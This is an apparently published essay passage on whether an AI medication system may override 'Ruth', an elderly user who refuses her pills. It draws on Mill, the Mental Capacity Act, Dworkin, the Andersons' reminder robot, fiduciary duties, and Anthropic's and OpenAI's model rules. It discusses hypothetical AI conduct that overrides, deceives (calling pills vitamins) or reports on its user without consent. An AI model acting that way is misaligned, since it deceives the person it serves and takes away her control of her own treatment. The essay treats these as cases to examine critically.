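In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines a man starting to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because the man does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks the man must judge for himself whether the risk is worth taking, and others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

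If Ruth refuses the pills because she thinks they are her late husband's, she is like Mill's traveller, who does not know the bridge is unsafe. Correcting her is soft paternalism. If she knows that the pills lower her risk of a stroke and would rather accept the risk than feel sick every day, forcing them on her is hard paternalism, which Mill rejects. Mill also justifies seizing the traveller only when there is no time to warn him. After a missed tablet there are usually hours to talk to Ruth, so the system can seldom use Mill's example to justify forcing her.

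In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 turns much of this into law. Its principles include the following:

- Others must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that she lacks it.
- They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to.
- An unwise decision does not by itself show that she lacks capacity.
- Anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests, and must first consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

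Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, so Ruth may be able to refuse a tablet on a day when she can't manage the sale of her house. She lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. She only needs to retain the information long enough to decide, so a decision she makes at breakfast is still valid if she has forgotten the conversation by lunchtime.

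Legal capacity depends on how she reaches a decision, whereas the off-switch game measures how often her decisions turn out badly. A system that raised its estimate of her incompetence after each unwise refusal would violate the third principle. If she has capacity, her refusal of treatment is binding, however low the system rates her competence.

Even if Ruth lacks capacity, that alone doesn't justify giving her the pills. Whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and, where practicable, the views of people close to her. For Ruth, the less restrictive options include showing her the label, asking what she dislikes about the pills, trying again in half an hour, and asking the doctor for a different tablet. All of these come well before telling her that the pills are vitamins. Under professional guidance on hiding medicines in food, carers should assess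 capacity first, involve the prescriber and review the decision.

Parliament wrote the Mental Capacity Act for human carers. It protects them from liability if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that they are acting in her best interests. It is unclear whose belief would count if an AI system decided alone. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on liberty did not authorise machines to make these decisions.

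### Ruth last year and Ruth this morning

Ruth could try to settle the question in advance, like Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Suppose Ruth wrote last year, "Make sure I take my heart pills, whatever I say." If she still has capacity, her refusal this morning prevails, because she can change her mind. If she has lost capacity, the note is evidence of what she wanted, and the people deciding for her must consider it. An advance refusal of treatment has more force, because doctors must follow it if it is valid and covers the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed.

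Philosophers disagree about how much authority such instructions should have over someone who has changed. The standard case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She read a mystery novel without following it, painted much the same picture every day, and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. In this hypothetical, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

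Dworkin thought Margo's carers should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes as she believes it should. Margo can no longer form views about her life as a whole, but she once did, and he thought her earlier self had the authority to decide how it should end. In his view, carers who treated her because she is cheerful would be overriding the values she lived by before her illness.

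Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives as a coherent story and would not want such a plan to count against them later. Healthy people also know little about what living with dementia will be like, and by the time they find out, they may be unable to revise the document. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone so deeply that it is doubtful whether the earlier person's choices should bind the later one. Whatever the answer, the woman now enjoys her days and would lose them if the document were followed.

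In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska proposed a position between them. She argued that someone with dementia who can't review her whole life may still value things rather than merely want them, and that carers should help her act on those values. If Ruth says she won't take the pills because she has always hated being fussed over, she is expressing a value, which deserves more weight than a dislike of the taste.

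Both main positions are riskier when a machine applies them. If it followed Dworkin, it could enforce last year's instructions every morning against a woman who no longer understands them, without the doubts that might make a nurse pause. If it followed Dresser, it would give great weight to her present contentment, which the machine itself can produce. Following Ruth's note also needs more justification than following Margo's document, because Margo asked to be left alone, while Ruth asked a system to act on her against her will.

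Instructions about procedure are easier to defend than instructions about the result. Ruth might write, "If I refuse my tablets, ask me why and try again after breakfast. If I still refuse, ring my daughter. Never tell me they're something else." This respects what she wanted when she wrote it without requiring anyone to force a tablet on her later. She could also set a date for reviewing the instructions and name somebody who can suspend them.

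### A robot that scores its duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built something close to this procedure. Their 2010 *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. The robot weighs three duties: doing good, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. A doctor enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot updates its scores as time passes and decides whether to remind the patient, accept a refusal or notify the doctor.

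The Andersons used a program to derive the rule for balancing the duties. The program looked for a principle consistent with all the verdicts in cases on which ethicists agreed. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the balance shifts. Ruth's pill is due at 8 o'clock. Suppose the possible harm from missing it rises steadily to a maximum of 2 points after eight hours, so that it reaches $t/4$ points after $t$ hours. Suppose also that another reminder intrudes on her autonomy by 0.5 points, and telling the doctor by 1 point.

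| Time | Possible harm so far | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 | Accepts her refusal |
| 10:00 | 0.5 | Is ready to remind her again |
| 12:00 | 1 | Is ready to tell the doctor |

The system would accept her refusal of a vitamin and leave her alone if skipping it could do her no harm. If she refused a medicine and the harm from missing it would peak in two hours, the system would be ready to contact the doctor at nine.

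The design's great advantage over the off-switch game is that the most the robot can do is tell a human being. It never tricks Ruth into taking the pill, so an error in its numbers leads to an unnecessary or late message. Its weakness is that the doctor's entries describe the medicine rather than the patient. The robot can't use them to tell whether she has mixed up her packets or thought about the side effects, and it can reach its decision without knowing her reasons. A nervous doctor who entered the maximum harm for everything would also leave Ruth with little privacy.

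### Loyalty, and a coach she can dismiss

Ruth may not want the doctor or her daughter to hear about every refusal. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should meet the legal standard for fiduciaries, such as lawyers and doctors, who must act loyally for the people who depend on them. Such an agent would act in good faith in the user's best interests, disclose conflicts of interest, and share private information only with the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances. By that standard, the Andersons' robot should get Ruth's agreement before it first messages the doctor or her daughter.

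The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest, which the other designs leave out. If the dispenser's manufacturer earns a commission on each refill, the system has to disclose this when it urges Ruth to take her pills. If her daughter pays for the subscription, the natural reading of the duty is that the system still works for Ruth.

Erickson wants the agent to be an adviser rather than a moral authority. It could decline to help with something egregious but should generally give a user information about a risky product, such as a vape, along with a warning. Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. These questions are sensible, though two loyal advisers could answer them differently. Critics may object that a tool can't owe anybody loyalty. Erickson replies that the duty could fall on the companies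 that design and deploy the agent. This seems right, because a company can be made to pay damages.

Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose how much the assistant pushes back, by selecting a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and overrule it in any of these roles. They argue that current assistants tend either to comply or to refuse bluntly, and that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. The coach could instead tie its objections to goals the user has stated. If it said to Ruth, "You told me you wanted to be fit for the wedding in June," she could answer that reason, perhaps by saying that she has decided not to go.

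This design suits a woman with capacity, because the final decision is hers. It is less suitable when she has mixed up the packets, since she can also override it by mistake. The design also assumes that she chose the coach knowing what it would do. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that efforts to promote flourishing can become paternalistic if a system has hidden assumptions about how people should live and presents its nudges as kindness.

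### The developers' own rules

A company building Ruth's system today would probably use a general-purpose model from a large developer, which comes with its own rules. Anthropic, for example, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not actively deceive the people it talks to or tell them lies, including white lies. Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and encourage only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy.

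OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises regularly. The late 2025 versions tell its models that by default they should not mislead users, either by stating falsehoods or by withholding something important. They also tell the models not to flatter or lecture users. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

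Under either document, the system should not tell Ruth that her heart pills are vitamins. Both would let it state its concern and then accept a considered refusal. They give much less guidance on a refusal that comes from a failing memory, because the companies wrote them mainly for assistants that answer requests. Neither contains a procedure for assessing capacity.

Under both companies' rules, the dispenser's manufacturer can also influence how the model treats Ruth. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so the manufacturer could tell the model to repeat a reminder after Ruth had asked it to stop, unless a higher rule forbade this. Anthropic likewise lets a business that deploys Claude restrict and adjust what it does, but not make it work against the user's basic interests. The model would have to judge whether a fifth reminder before nine o'clock does that.

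### Who hears the appeal

Suppose that the system has overruled Ruth, or has let her refuse something she badly needed, and somebody wants to challenge the decision.

| Design | Who makes the decision | Who can hear an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The system, from its estimates of the pills and of Ruth | Nobody, unless the designers add a person or a manual override |
| Mental Capacity Act | Ruth if she has capacity, and otherwise whoever is responsible for the decision | The Court of Protection, which handles disputes about capacity and best interests |
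| The Andersons' robot | The robot, from the doctor's entries | The doctor, who can change the entries |
| Fiduciary design | The system, with a duty of loyalty to Ruth | A court, if the law imposes the duty on the company |
| User-selected pushback | Ruth | Ruth, who can overrule the system or change its role |
| Developers' written rules | The model, within the manufacturer's instructions | The manufacturer or the developer, though general consumer law still applies |

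A court can correct a pattern of bad decisions, but it will not hear a case before the next dose is due. Only Ruth and the doctor could reverse a decision the same morning, and Ruth's right to do so is least useful when she does not realise that the system has overruled her, as when it has told her that the pills are vitamins. If it tells her openly that it is ringing her daughter because she refused them, she can take the phone and explain why.
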